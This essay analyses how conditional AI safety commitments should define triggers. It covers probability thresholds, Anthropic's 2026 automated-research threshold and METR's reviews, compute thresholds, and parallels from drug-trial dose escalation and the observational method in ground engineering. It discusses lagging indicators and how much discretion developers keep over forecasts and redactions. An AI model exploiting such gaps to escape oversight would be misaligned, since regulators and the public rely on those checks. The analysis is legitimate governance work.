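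OpenAI did something similar. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology, which METR quotes as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. In July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having reached that level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, so this time it was acting on uncertainty about a finished model rather than an expectation about future ones.

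A developer with poor tests can go longer without safeguards if a duty begins only when testers observe the ability. If the duty instead applies until testers rule the ability out, poor tests bring the safeguards on sooner, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. The developer may also stop testing and accept the safeguards, which is fine if they are strong enough for whatever the model can do.

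This kind of precaution doesn't by itself solve the problem of training. Anthropic drew its conclusion from tests on a finished model. Before a model exists, a developer can rule out an ability only with a forecast whose upper bound it trusts.

### How likely is likely enough

How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a delay costs C, and proceeding costs L if the model turns out to be dangerous and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that the model will be dangerous, proceeding costs pL on average. Delay is better when

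pL > C, or p > C/L

If a delay does 1 unit of harm and proceeding wrongly does 20, the developer should delay whenever the probability that proceeding is wrong is above 5 percent. (If a delay does harm only when it is needless, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.) Weather forecasters use the same rule to advise people whether to protect crops from an unlikely frost.

At a probability of 8 percent, proceeding has an expected loss of 1.6 and delay has a loss of 1, so the commitment applies even though there is a 92 percent chance that the model is harmless. The developer can therefore truthfully announce that it has not observed the ability, doesn't think the model has it, and has met the trigger.

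Most of the alarms under such a rule will be false. If 20 models each have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, the developer will delay all of them, and on average one will be dangerous. If a disaster does 20 times as much harm as a delay, the 20 delays together do as much harm as the one disaster would have. A run of harmless models is therefore no evidence that the rule is too strict, though it will look that way to the people who had to wait.

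Less burdensome precautions are worth taking at lower probabilities. Suppose stronger security has a burden of 0.2 and prevents half of the loss of 20. It is worthwhile above 2 percent. Once it is in place, a pause with a burden of 1 can prevent only the remaining loss of 10, so the pause is worthwhile only above 10 percent. This is one reason Anthropic could switch on ASL-3 with little evidence of danger, because it had prepared the safeguards and they didn't stop it from releasing the model. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards.

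The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the cost of its own delay, but other people would bear most of the harm from a biological weapon. If a company counts only a tenth of the loss of 20 as its own, it will delay only when danger is more likely than not, which is also what "expect" ordinarily means. If the loss is instead 2,000 times the cost of delay, the rule requires delay whenever the probability of danger is above 0.05 percent, and no forecaster can tell a probability of 0.05 percent from one of 0.5 percent. In practice the developer would always have to delay until its safeguards were ready, so the commitment would no longer be conditional.

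None of the policies discussed here gives a probability, so a developer can describe an 8 percent chance either as something it doesn't expect or as something it can't rule out. Most past forecasts of AI capabilities were too low, so a developer should also adjust its own estimate upwards before comparing it with the limit.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

In 2026, Anthropic had to apply a trigger of this kind to itself. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, which could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Under the Anthropic policy that took effect in July, the company meets the threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

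The policy sets three conditions for a dramatic acceleration. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the usual rate, or two years' progress in one. The usual rate here means both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

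These conditions require different amounts of evidence. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but AI's part in it only has to be plausible. The condition about further acceleration requires a forecast even when Anthropic has already observed the doubling.

An earlier dispute had shown how hard this would be to judge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and asked for more leading indicators, which change before the thing they are meant to predict.

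### Less than two, or about two

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models up to July 15. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, the company also wrote that it was less confident than before of being below the threshold.

METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

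The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small. On the illustrative figures in Anthropic's policy, effective compute would grow about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. If the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure had nearly an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic had reasons to put that chance lower, but even a 20 percent chance would have been four times the limit in the example above.

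METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

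The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

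METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is still enough for the policy, which doesn't require AI to have caused the whole doubling.

Other readers drew different conclusions from the same graph. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

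The date on which the commitment would have applied depends heavily on its wording.

| Wording | Evidence | When it would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling observed | Benchmark estimate of 1.9, range 1.5 to 2.8 | Not clearly by the end of October |
| Doubling expected | Anthropic's forecasts for future models | November 10 at the latest |
| Doubling not ruled out | Private report: a factor above two is plausible | August at the latest |

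### Why the evidence comes late

A benchmark score lags behind research because it changes only after the research has produced a model. Suppose a company's research doubles in speed on January 1, and new ideas take six months to reach a finished model. The first model to reflect the speedup appears in July. One good model might be luck, so the company waits for two more, in September and November, and finishes testing the last one in December. By then its researchers have worked at double speed for eleven months and done research that would have taken 22 months at the old pace.

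A company's released models show the acceleration even later than its internal models do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at about 1.7. The estimate rose to about 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. Benchmarks also become less informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

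Cotra's argument suggests that a company could look earlier, at the pace of algorithmic progress. In the policy's illustrative numbers, computation and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, which makes overall progress ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress, or 81-fold, into one. If computation still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra puts the required speed-up at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

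Researchers also need computation for their experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of that. If labour and computation matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or between four and nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. These figures are rough, but if the reasoning is approximately right, researchers should become several times faster well before the company's models start improving twice as fast, and a company could set an alert threshold at that speedup in research.

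How fast researchers work is hard to measure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. People may feel much faster because AI does parts of their work quickly, even though the experiments they are waiting for take as long as ever.

### Three versions of a securities filing

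Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks in a securities filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In the original, dated October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2 it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until later, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research.

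On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models. It removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It kept the admission about the past and explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

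One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses a single model while the other statement concerns the direction of the company's research. A developer that had to wait until Mythos 5.2 met the threshold would still have been waiting on November 10.

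It is less clear what the determination obliged Anthropic to do, and the company wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. If the threshold counts as crossed only because the company expects it to be, there may be no such model yet. A clause that lets expectation count as the trigger should also make the duties apply from that point. Otherwise the company can meet the trigger early but have no resulting duties until the model exists.

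### Who forecasts, and who can check

A forecast leaves a lot of discretion to whoever makes it, and in these commitments that person works for the developer. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It could probably have reached the same conclusion some weeks earlier or later, and no one could have proved it wrong.

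An early determination can bring costly safeguards and unwelcome attention. But a company selling shares may benefit from telling investors that its progress has doubled, and it may be legally liable if it leaves a serious risk out of a filing. This may be why Anthropic wrote so candidly about its past failure to notice acceleration, though the timing also fits METR's study, which was nearly finished when the November 2 version appeared.

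A company would still have discretion if the trigger said "observe" instead of "expect". METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices about the analysis, and an observed trigger requires those choices too. A company can reduce its discretion by specifying in advance the measure, the models to include, the period for comparison, the probability that counts as expecting something and how far ahead to look. If it also records its forecasts, outsiders can later compare them with the results and see whether they were consistently too low.

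Outsiders can't do that if the evidence is secret. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, including forecasts for future models. The public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

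This defence justifies withholding methods better than it justifies withholding conclusions. Publishing methods that helped competitors accelerate would bring forward the danger that the threshold is about. But competitors would learn little about how to accelerate from a sentence such as "we expect 2.3 times the old pace by June, with 70 percent confidence", and anyone could check that forecast in June.

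Unlike the public, an evaluator with access to a company's data can check whether a forecast follows from it. METR had good access, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers of a risk report see everything except what the company must legally withhold, and they publish an opinion on whether the company's redactions are justified. Mowshowitz goes further, endorsing the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

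### Counting computation instead

A proxy trigger avoids most of these disputes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

A developer usually learns this before training begins. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs 1.02 × 10^25 operations. On 20,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take about two weeks. An auditor with the chip count and the schedule could repeat the calculation without knowing anything about the model's abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly uses a threshold of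 10^26 operations, and it counts computation that a developer intends to use.

The drawback is that the relationship between computation and danger keeps changing. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is below the European figure, but a cheap improvement worth a factor of 5, like many that Davidson and colleagues studied, would make it perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning further widen the gap between measured computation and performance, especially if developers add them after the original count.

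METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computation, so a regulator tracking only computation would have seen nothing unusual. On the policy's illustrative numbers, after a year at double the pace, a training run of 10^25 operations would be as productive as a run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations at the start of the year.

Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its compute total. The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. These corrections require some of the judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid. If officials revise the threshold only every few years, it will also lag behind developers'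 methods, which change every few months.

Computation therefore works better as a trigger for notice than for a pause. Giving notice is a very small burden on a developer, so the probability rule supports requiring it even when most models above the figure are harmless. Stopping every run at 10^25 operations would be a far greater burden and would still miss a smaller model that became dangerous through better training.

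## How clinical trials write the clause

The organisers of a drug trial choose the dose in advance, just as developers choose the amount of computation for a training run, but neither group can tell from that choice how much harm will follow. So in a first-in-human trial, where people take a new drug for the first time, the organisers can't be sure of keeping a promise never to give a toxic dose.

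Trial rules replace that promise with several smaller ones that doctors can check during the trial. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, writes a protocol that sets how small the first dose will be, how long to wait after it, how fast to raise the dose and which reactions will stop the trial. The drug can still poison someone even if the sponsor keeps all of these promises. Disasters in 1993, 2006 and 2016 each showed that a clause was missing or too weak.

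### The first dose

The main European text is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). It is still the current version, according to the agency's accompanying web page, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*.

A sponsor can choose a starting dose by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and estimating what dose would give a person the same exposure to the drug. It can also start from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, which researchers estimate partly from experiments on human cells. The second dose is usually much lower, and it is the safer choice when it is unclear whether the animal results apply to people.

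The sponsor then divides by a safety factor. The guideline gives no standard figure, but the factor should reflect how new the drug is, how steeply its effects rise with the dose, whether they are long-lasting or irreversible, and how relevant the test animals were to humans.

Suppose animals tolerated the equivalent of 100 mg in a person, while cell experiments suggest that the drug starts to act at 2 mg. With a safety factor of 10, the trial would start at 10 mg based on the animal evidence or 0.2 mg based on the cell evidence. If the useful dose is about 20 mg and the doctors double the dose each time, they need one increase to reach it from 10 mg and seven from 0.2 mg.

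In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. The starting dose was about a five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes all six had a violent immune reaction, and within hours they were in intensive care (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). All of them survived. The drug acts far more strongly on human immune cells than on those of monkeys, so the monkey data didn't predict a safe human dose, even with a 500-fold reduction.

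In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on using detailed computer models of the body to estimate the smallest active dose. The agency presents this as part of a move away from basing first doses on animal toxicology.

### One participant first

The London team had also given the men the drug about ten minutes apart. The reaction took around an hour to appear, so most of the group had received the drug before anyone could see its effects. If the team had waited a day after dosing the first man, it would have harmed one person instead of six.

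A UK expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of a drug like this to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, from the European Union's research news service CORDIS, reports that the group also thought drugs affecting the immune system might be better tested first in patients than in healthy volunteers.

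This practice is now called sentinel dosing. Under the 2017 guideline, "a single subject receives a single dose" before the rest of the cohort (the group assigned to the same dose). The guideline calls for this in every cohort but lets the sponsor set the length of the wait, since some drugs act within minutes and others take days. In the United States, FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives, as one example of a reason to block a trial, a plan to dose everyone at the same time with a drug that has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

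Sentinel dosing works well against a reaction that appears quickly and affects nearly everyone, as TGN1412's did. It is a weak test for less common reactions. If a dose harms 30 percent of people, there is a 70 percent chance that the first participant will be fine.

### Limits on each increase

The protocol must state the largest permitted dose increase from one cohort to the next. Increases should be smaller if the drug's effects rise steeply with the dose, or if doctors might not notice a problem until it is irreversible. This resembles the step rule for staged training, and the sponsor has the same trouble estimating how steeply the effects rise.

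Many cancer trials raise the dose on a fixed schedule in which the percentage increases shrink. In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) multiplied the dose by 2, then 1.67, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.33. From a first dose of 100 units, the next four are 200, 334, 501 and about 701.

The protocol also sets a maximum exposure, which the team must compare with the highest exposure in any one participant. If the limit is 100 and a cohort averages 80, a single participant at 105 stops further dose increases. In healthy volunteers, the maximum should generally stay within the range where the drug has its intended effect. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the highest dose that healthy people can tolerate.

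A sponsor can exceed the maximum only through a substantial amendment, a change to the protocol that needs official approval. The protocol can let the team decide on its own to take longer reviewing one cohort before dosing the next, but shortening the review "should always require a substantial amendment".

### Stopping rules

The guideline calls for "unambiguous stopping rules which result in an immediate stop to dosing". In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious adverse reaction, or after two severe reactions in the same cohort that don't meet the formal definition of serious. A reaction counts if it is "at least possibly related" to the drug, so doctors don't have to establish the cause before they stop. Waiting to do so could harm other participants.

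In January 2016, healthy volunteers in a French trial were taking repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, a drug for nerve pain from the Portuguese company Bial. One man fell ill and went to hospital, and the next morning staff gave the others in his group another dose. The first man died, and others were seriously injured. According to *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017), a note by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the trial prompted the European Medicines Agency's 2017 revision of its guideline.

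On that first evening, nobody could know whether the drug had caused the illness. A rule that required proof before stopping doses would have allowed the next one, while a rule that required only a possible link would have prevented it. In the terms used for AI commitments, the second rule's trigger is that the danger has not been ruled out.

After a stop, the team can restart without new approval only if its review reaches a conclusion that the protocol provided for. The team may not repeat a dose that met a rule for stopping dose increases, and any further group it tests must receive a lower dose.

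### Who can halt a trial

A safety committee often decides whether a trial moves on to the next dose. The guideline requires the committee's written conclusions before the trial proceeds, but only recommends that sponsors consider including experts from outside the study. A committee made up entirely of the sponsor's staff could therefore comply.

In the United States, the FDA can stop a trial even if the committee disagrees. A sponsor must apply to the FDA before giving anyone an experimental drug, and can start the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one under way. Section 312.42 of the federal drug regulations covers these holds, and was last amended in 2009 according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

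The FDA can put an early trial on hold if participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the sponsor's application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. The second ground lets the agency block a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous, which nobody could do before the first dose.

An FDA official can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. Participants already on the drug normally come off it, and the trial resumes only when FDA tells the sponsor that it may. If a sponsor itself determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the trials that present that risk within five working days. Five working days would have been far too slow in London or in France, so participants depend on the protocol's stopping rules in the first hours.

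FDA began a pilot program in 2026 to start first-in-human trials sooner, partly by reviewing sections of an application as sponsors complete them. FDA can still impose clinical holds, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) noted when the program was still a proposal.

### The 3+3 design

Cancer trials follow different rules because many cancer drugs are toxic at useful doses. The participants are patients, often ones whom standard treatment no longer helps. The aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose that causes unacceptable reactions, known as dose-limiting toxicities, in no more than a chosen share of patients.

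In the most common method, the 3+3 design, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, they move up to the next dose. If one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of those three does. If two or more patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, the trial stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

Let p be the probability that a dose causes such a reaction in a patient. All three patients escape it with probability (1 − p)^3. Exactly one of the first three has it with probability 3p(1 − p)^2, and the next three then all escape with probability (1 − p)^3. So the chance of moving up is

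(1 − p)^3 + 3p(1 − p)^5

| Share of patients with a toxic reaction | Chance that the trial moves up to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that harms three patients in ten is about as likely to pass as to fail. Suppose a trial's doses harm 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of patients, in that order. The chance that the first three pass and the trial reaches the last is 0.91 × 0.71 × 0.49, or about 32 percent. Each decision rests on very little evidence. Even at a dose that harms 63 percent of patients, three in a row would escape harm 5 percent of the time.

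The 3+3 design also underdoses patients. In simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, about half the patients in 3+3 trials received less than the maximum tolerated dose, and for a cancer patient a lower dose may have no effect.

In *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) objected that the 3+3 design uses only the results at the current dose, and cited a UK working group's advice against using it. But in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found that about 74 percent of the cancer trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used it. They thought it worked well in practice, though they wanted more trials to use statistical models. In *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013) suggested that it may survive only because it is so easy to explain.

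### Designs that fit a curve

The continual reassessment method uses all the results so far to estimate the toxicity of every dose, including doses that nobody has taken yet. Before the trial, doctors guess the share of patients that each dose will harm, and choose a target, usually between 20 and 35 percent. In one common version, the model raises every guess to the same power:

estimated toxicity = (initial guess)^k

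If k is 1, the estimates equal the original guesses. If patients have more toxicity than expected, k falls below 1 and all the estimates rise. The team updates k after each patient or cohort and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

Suppose the doctors guess 5, 12, 25, 40 and 55 percent for five doses, with a target of 25. They expect the third dose to be right but start lower. After some early reactions, k drops to 0.6, and the estimates become 17, 28, 44, 58 and 70 percent. The second dose is now closest to the target. A more cautious team, which chooses the closest dose whose estimate doesn't exceed the target, would go back to the first.

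Escalation with overdose control adds an explicit limit on the risk of going too high. *GUIP1*, a paper on software for these trials, gives the rule as

P(maximum tolerated dose ≤ x | results so far) ≤ α

Here x is the next dose and α is the cap on the probability of an overdose, often 25 percent. A trial of the cancer drug ceritinib used that figure, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. If the model estimates that probability at 10 percent for the third dose, 22 percent for the fourth and 41 percent for the fifth, the doctors can go as high as the fourth.

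Under the probability rule for triggers met by expectation, a 25 percent cap on the chance of an overdose makes sense if an overdose is three or four times as bad as holding back. That cap may be reasonable for a patient with advanced cancer, but it is five times the limit in the earlier example of a developer weighing a delay against a dangerous model.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated all three designs. They assumed in every simulation that the right dose harmed 20 percent of patients, but varied how toxic the next dose up was.

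| Toxicity of the next dose up | Design | Trials that chose the right dose | Patients who received too high a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 3+3 | 68% | 18% |
| 71% | Continual reassessment | 76% | 9% |
| 71% | Overdose control | 70% | 12% |
| 42% | 3+3 | 49% | 23% |
| 42% | Continual reassessment | 74% | 15% |
| 42% | Overdose control | 57% | 30% |
| 34% | 3+3 | 37% | 24% |
| 34% | Continual reassessment | 54% | 16% |
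| 34% | Overdose control | 40% | 36% |

The design with an overdose cap gave more overdoses than 3+3 in two of the three cases. The cap limits a probability that the model calculates from its assumptions and data from a handful of patients. If those assumptions don't match the drug, the actual share of overdoses can be higher. But the design did worst where an overdose mattered least, when the next dose up harmed 34 percent of patients instead of 20. It gave far fewer overdoses when the next dose harmed 71 percent.

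*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* cites other simulations in which model-based designs chose the right dose more often and gave fewer overdoses than 3+3. But model-based designs need reasonable initial guesses. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with only three doses and found no benefit from continual reassessment over 3+3. On average, 3+3 chose the right dose 46 percent of the time, while continual reassessment did so between 36 and 49 percent of the time, depending on the guesses and the cohort size.

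Some teams raise the cap during a trial as they learn more. Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials*, showed that this can make the method recommend a higher dose immediately after a patient has had a toxic reaction. This can happen if the cap rises on a schedule that ignores how patients are doing, but not if the cap is fixed.

Li and colleagues report that many doctors see model-based designs as a black box. A compromise is to use a statistical model to work out the decisions before the trial and print them in a table. *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives an example with a target toxicity rate of 30 percent. The team raises the dose if at most 23.6 percent of patients at the current dose have toxic reactions, and lowers it if at least 35.8 percent do. With six patients, the team raises the dose if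 one has a reaction and keeps it the same if two do.

### Toxicity that appears late

All these designs assume that doctors will see a reaction before they decide on the next dose. In 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health were treating 15 patients with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. The drug seemed safe until the thirteenth week, when one patient's liver failed. The doctors stopped it for everyone, but six more patients later developed severe liver damage. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

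The stopping rule worked as well as it could have, but the harm was already under way. In the notation for late-observed triggers, *o* came in the thirteenth week, after *h* had passed for several patients. Earlier trials of the drug had treated people for no more than four weeks. The weak clause was the one that set how long doctors gave the drug and watched people before treating others for longer.

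Cancer trials traditionally count only reactions in the first cycle of treatment, which usually lasts a few weeks. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* notes that newer cancer drugs can cause harm after that, and reports a proposal to extend the observation period. But with a 12-week period and five doses, a trial that waits for each cohort to finish before starting the next takes at least 60 weeks.

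Time-to-event designs let the trial continue while doctors are still watching earlier patients. A patient who has had a toxic reaction counts in full. A patient who has been well so far counts only in proportion to the time observed. If someone has completed a fraction w of the observation period, and the model gives the dose a toxicity of p, the probability of seeing no reaction yet is

1 − wp

Suppose four patients have taken a dose and all are well. One has completed the 12 weeks, and the others are at weeks 3, 6 and 9. Together they count as 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.5 patients without a reaction. Under the 3+3 design, investigators would have to ignore the three patients who haven't finished or wait for them.

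These weights assume that a reaction is equally likely at any point in the period. If all the reactions come in the last three weeks, a patient who is well at week 9 provides no evidence of safety but still counts as three quarters of a safe patient. Designers who expect late reactions can use weights that grow slowly at first. No weighting helps with a reaction that comes after the period ends, so a design with a four-week period would have missed the harm fialuridine caused in week 13.

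### What carries over to AI training

A developer that trains a model in stages acts much like a doctor who raises a dose in steps. Both start where they have good reason to expect no harm, and both choose that point using results from substitutes, such as animals or smaller models. Those results can be misleading in both cases. Tests in monkeys did not reveal the danger of TGN1412 because monkeys lacked the relevant response, and tests on small models may not reveal a dangerous ability because those models never succeed at the task.

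Limits written in advance would also work well in safety policies, and the lopsided rule on waiting times would be easy to copy. A policy could let the developer test more often or widen its safety margin freely, but require outside approval to test less often or narrow the margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company and its board decide on such a relaxation themselves, whereas a trial sponsor that wanted to relax its protocol after a bad reaction would have to persuade a regulator.

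Developers could also apply the time-to-event weights to internal use of a new model. If they expect most problems to appear within 12 weeks, three weeks without a problem should count as a quarter of a clean result, or less if problems are likely to come late.

### Where the comparison fails

The people at risk in a trial have agreed to take part, unlike the people a stolen model could harm, and the drug can't spread beyond them. A drug also leaves the body after doctors stop giving it, though its effects may last, while a model's weights remain until someone deletes every copy.

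This changes how much overshoot is acceptable. A 3+3 trial finds the maximum tolerated dose by going past it, and the continual reassessment method targets a dose that seriously harms about a quarter of patients. A developer that used this approach to find where an ability becomes dangerous would have to train the dangerous model. The rules for healthy volunteers are a better guide, because under them the sponsor should stop once the drug has its intended effect, without looking for the highest tolerable dose.

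Researchers running trials also learn from repetition. Each participant is a new case, so the results from three people, and then six, gradually narrow the estimate of how often a dose does harm. But a developer trains its largest model only once. It can ask that model thousands of questions, but if testers have failed to bring out an ability, all the answers share the same fault. Sentinel dosing also relies on repetition, since the wait after the first participant protects the second. Training has no equivalent, because the first model to have the ability is already the hazard, though a developer could give a finished model to a few employees before the rest.

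Finally, a sponsor has to satisfy an agency that can stop the trial if the agency has too little information. An equivalent rule for AI would let a regulator delay a training run when the developer's forecast was too weak to support an upper bound. The regulator would not have to show that the model would be dangerous. Under the companies' own policies, the developer judges whether its forecast is good enough.

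## How engineering codes write the clause

Like AI developers, engineers building a tunnel or dam get only one attempt at it, so they have to learn about it as they build. Ground engineers have rules for starting work before they know how the ground will behave. Nuclear engineers have an advantage because they can forecast the point at which a reactor becomes dangerous while they are still safely below it.

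### The observational method

Before digging a deep pit in a city, engineers drill boreholes and test soil samples. The samples cover only a tiny part of the ground, and worse soil may lie between the boreholes. The engineers can design for the worst soil that could plausibly be there, which is expensive and often unnecessary. Or they can use the observational method, in which they start with a cheaper design, measure how far the walls of the pit move as they dig, and add support if the walls move too much.

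Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer, set out the observational method in eight steps in his 1969 lecture *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*. Engineers first explore the ground well enough to know its general nature. They work out the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable departures from them, and base the design on the most probable. They choose what to measure during the work, and calculate the values they expect under both the probable and the worst conditions. They decide in advance how to respond to every significant departure they can foresee. Then they build, measure, and change the design to suit what they find. Peck thought the advance decisions mattered most, and that engineers who skipped them were using the method in name only.

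Early readings are useful because engineers have also calculated what to expect in the worst conditions. Suppose they plan a pit 30 metres deep and expect the wall to move 20 mm by the time they reach 10 metres, or 45 mm if the ground is as bad as it could be. If they measure 40 mm, they know the ground is probably bad with two thirds of the digging still to do. A developer could do the same by writing down, for each checkpoint, its central forecast of the score and the score it would expect if the finished model were going to cross the threshold.

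### What Eurocode 7 requires

Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground engineering, was the first code of practice to permit the method explicitly, in its 2004 edition. Clause 2.7 is short. Hardy, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Do partial factors have a role in verifying the ultimate limit state*, counted 221 words on the observational method, compared with 12 pages on ordinary design by calculation. Before construction starts, the engineers must:

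- set acceptable limits of behaviour
- assess the range of possible behaviour and show an "acceptable probability" that the actual behaviour will stay within the limits
- plan monitoring that will reveal whether it does
- make sure that they can take readings and analyse them quickly enough for the speed at which the situation could change
- prepare contingency actions for behaviour outside the limits.

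During construction, they must assess the results at appropriate stages and carry out the contingency actions if the structure exceeds the limits.

In the notation for late-observed triggers, the requirements on monitoring, speed and contingency actions together mean that *o* + *r* must come before *h*, and the engineers have to establish this before they dig. AI companies' policies generally set thresholds and test schedules without requiring anyone to show, before training starts, that a bad result would arrive early enough to act on.

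The second generation of Eurocode 7 came out between October 2024 and April 2025 and will fully replace the first by 2028. *2nd generation of Eurocode 7* (Schweckendiek and Korff, 2026) reproduces the new clause, 4.7, which is stricter than the old one in one important respect. If monitoring can't detect a failure as it begins, "the Observational Method shall not be used".

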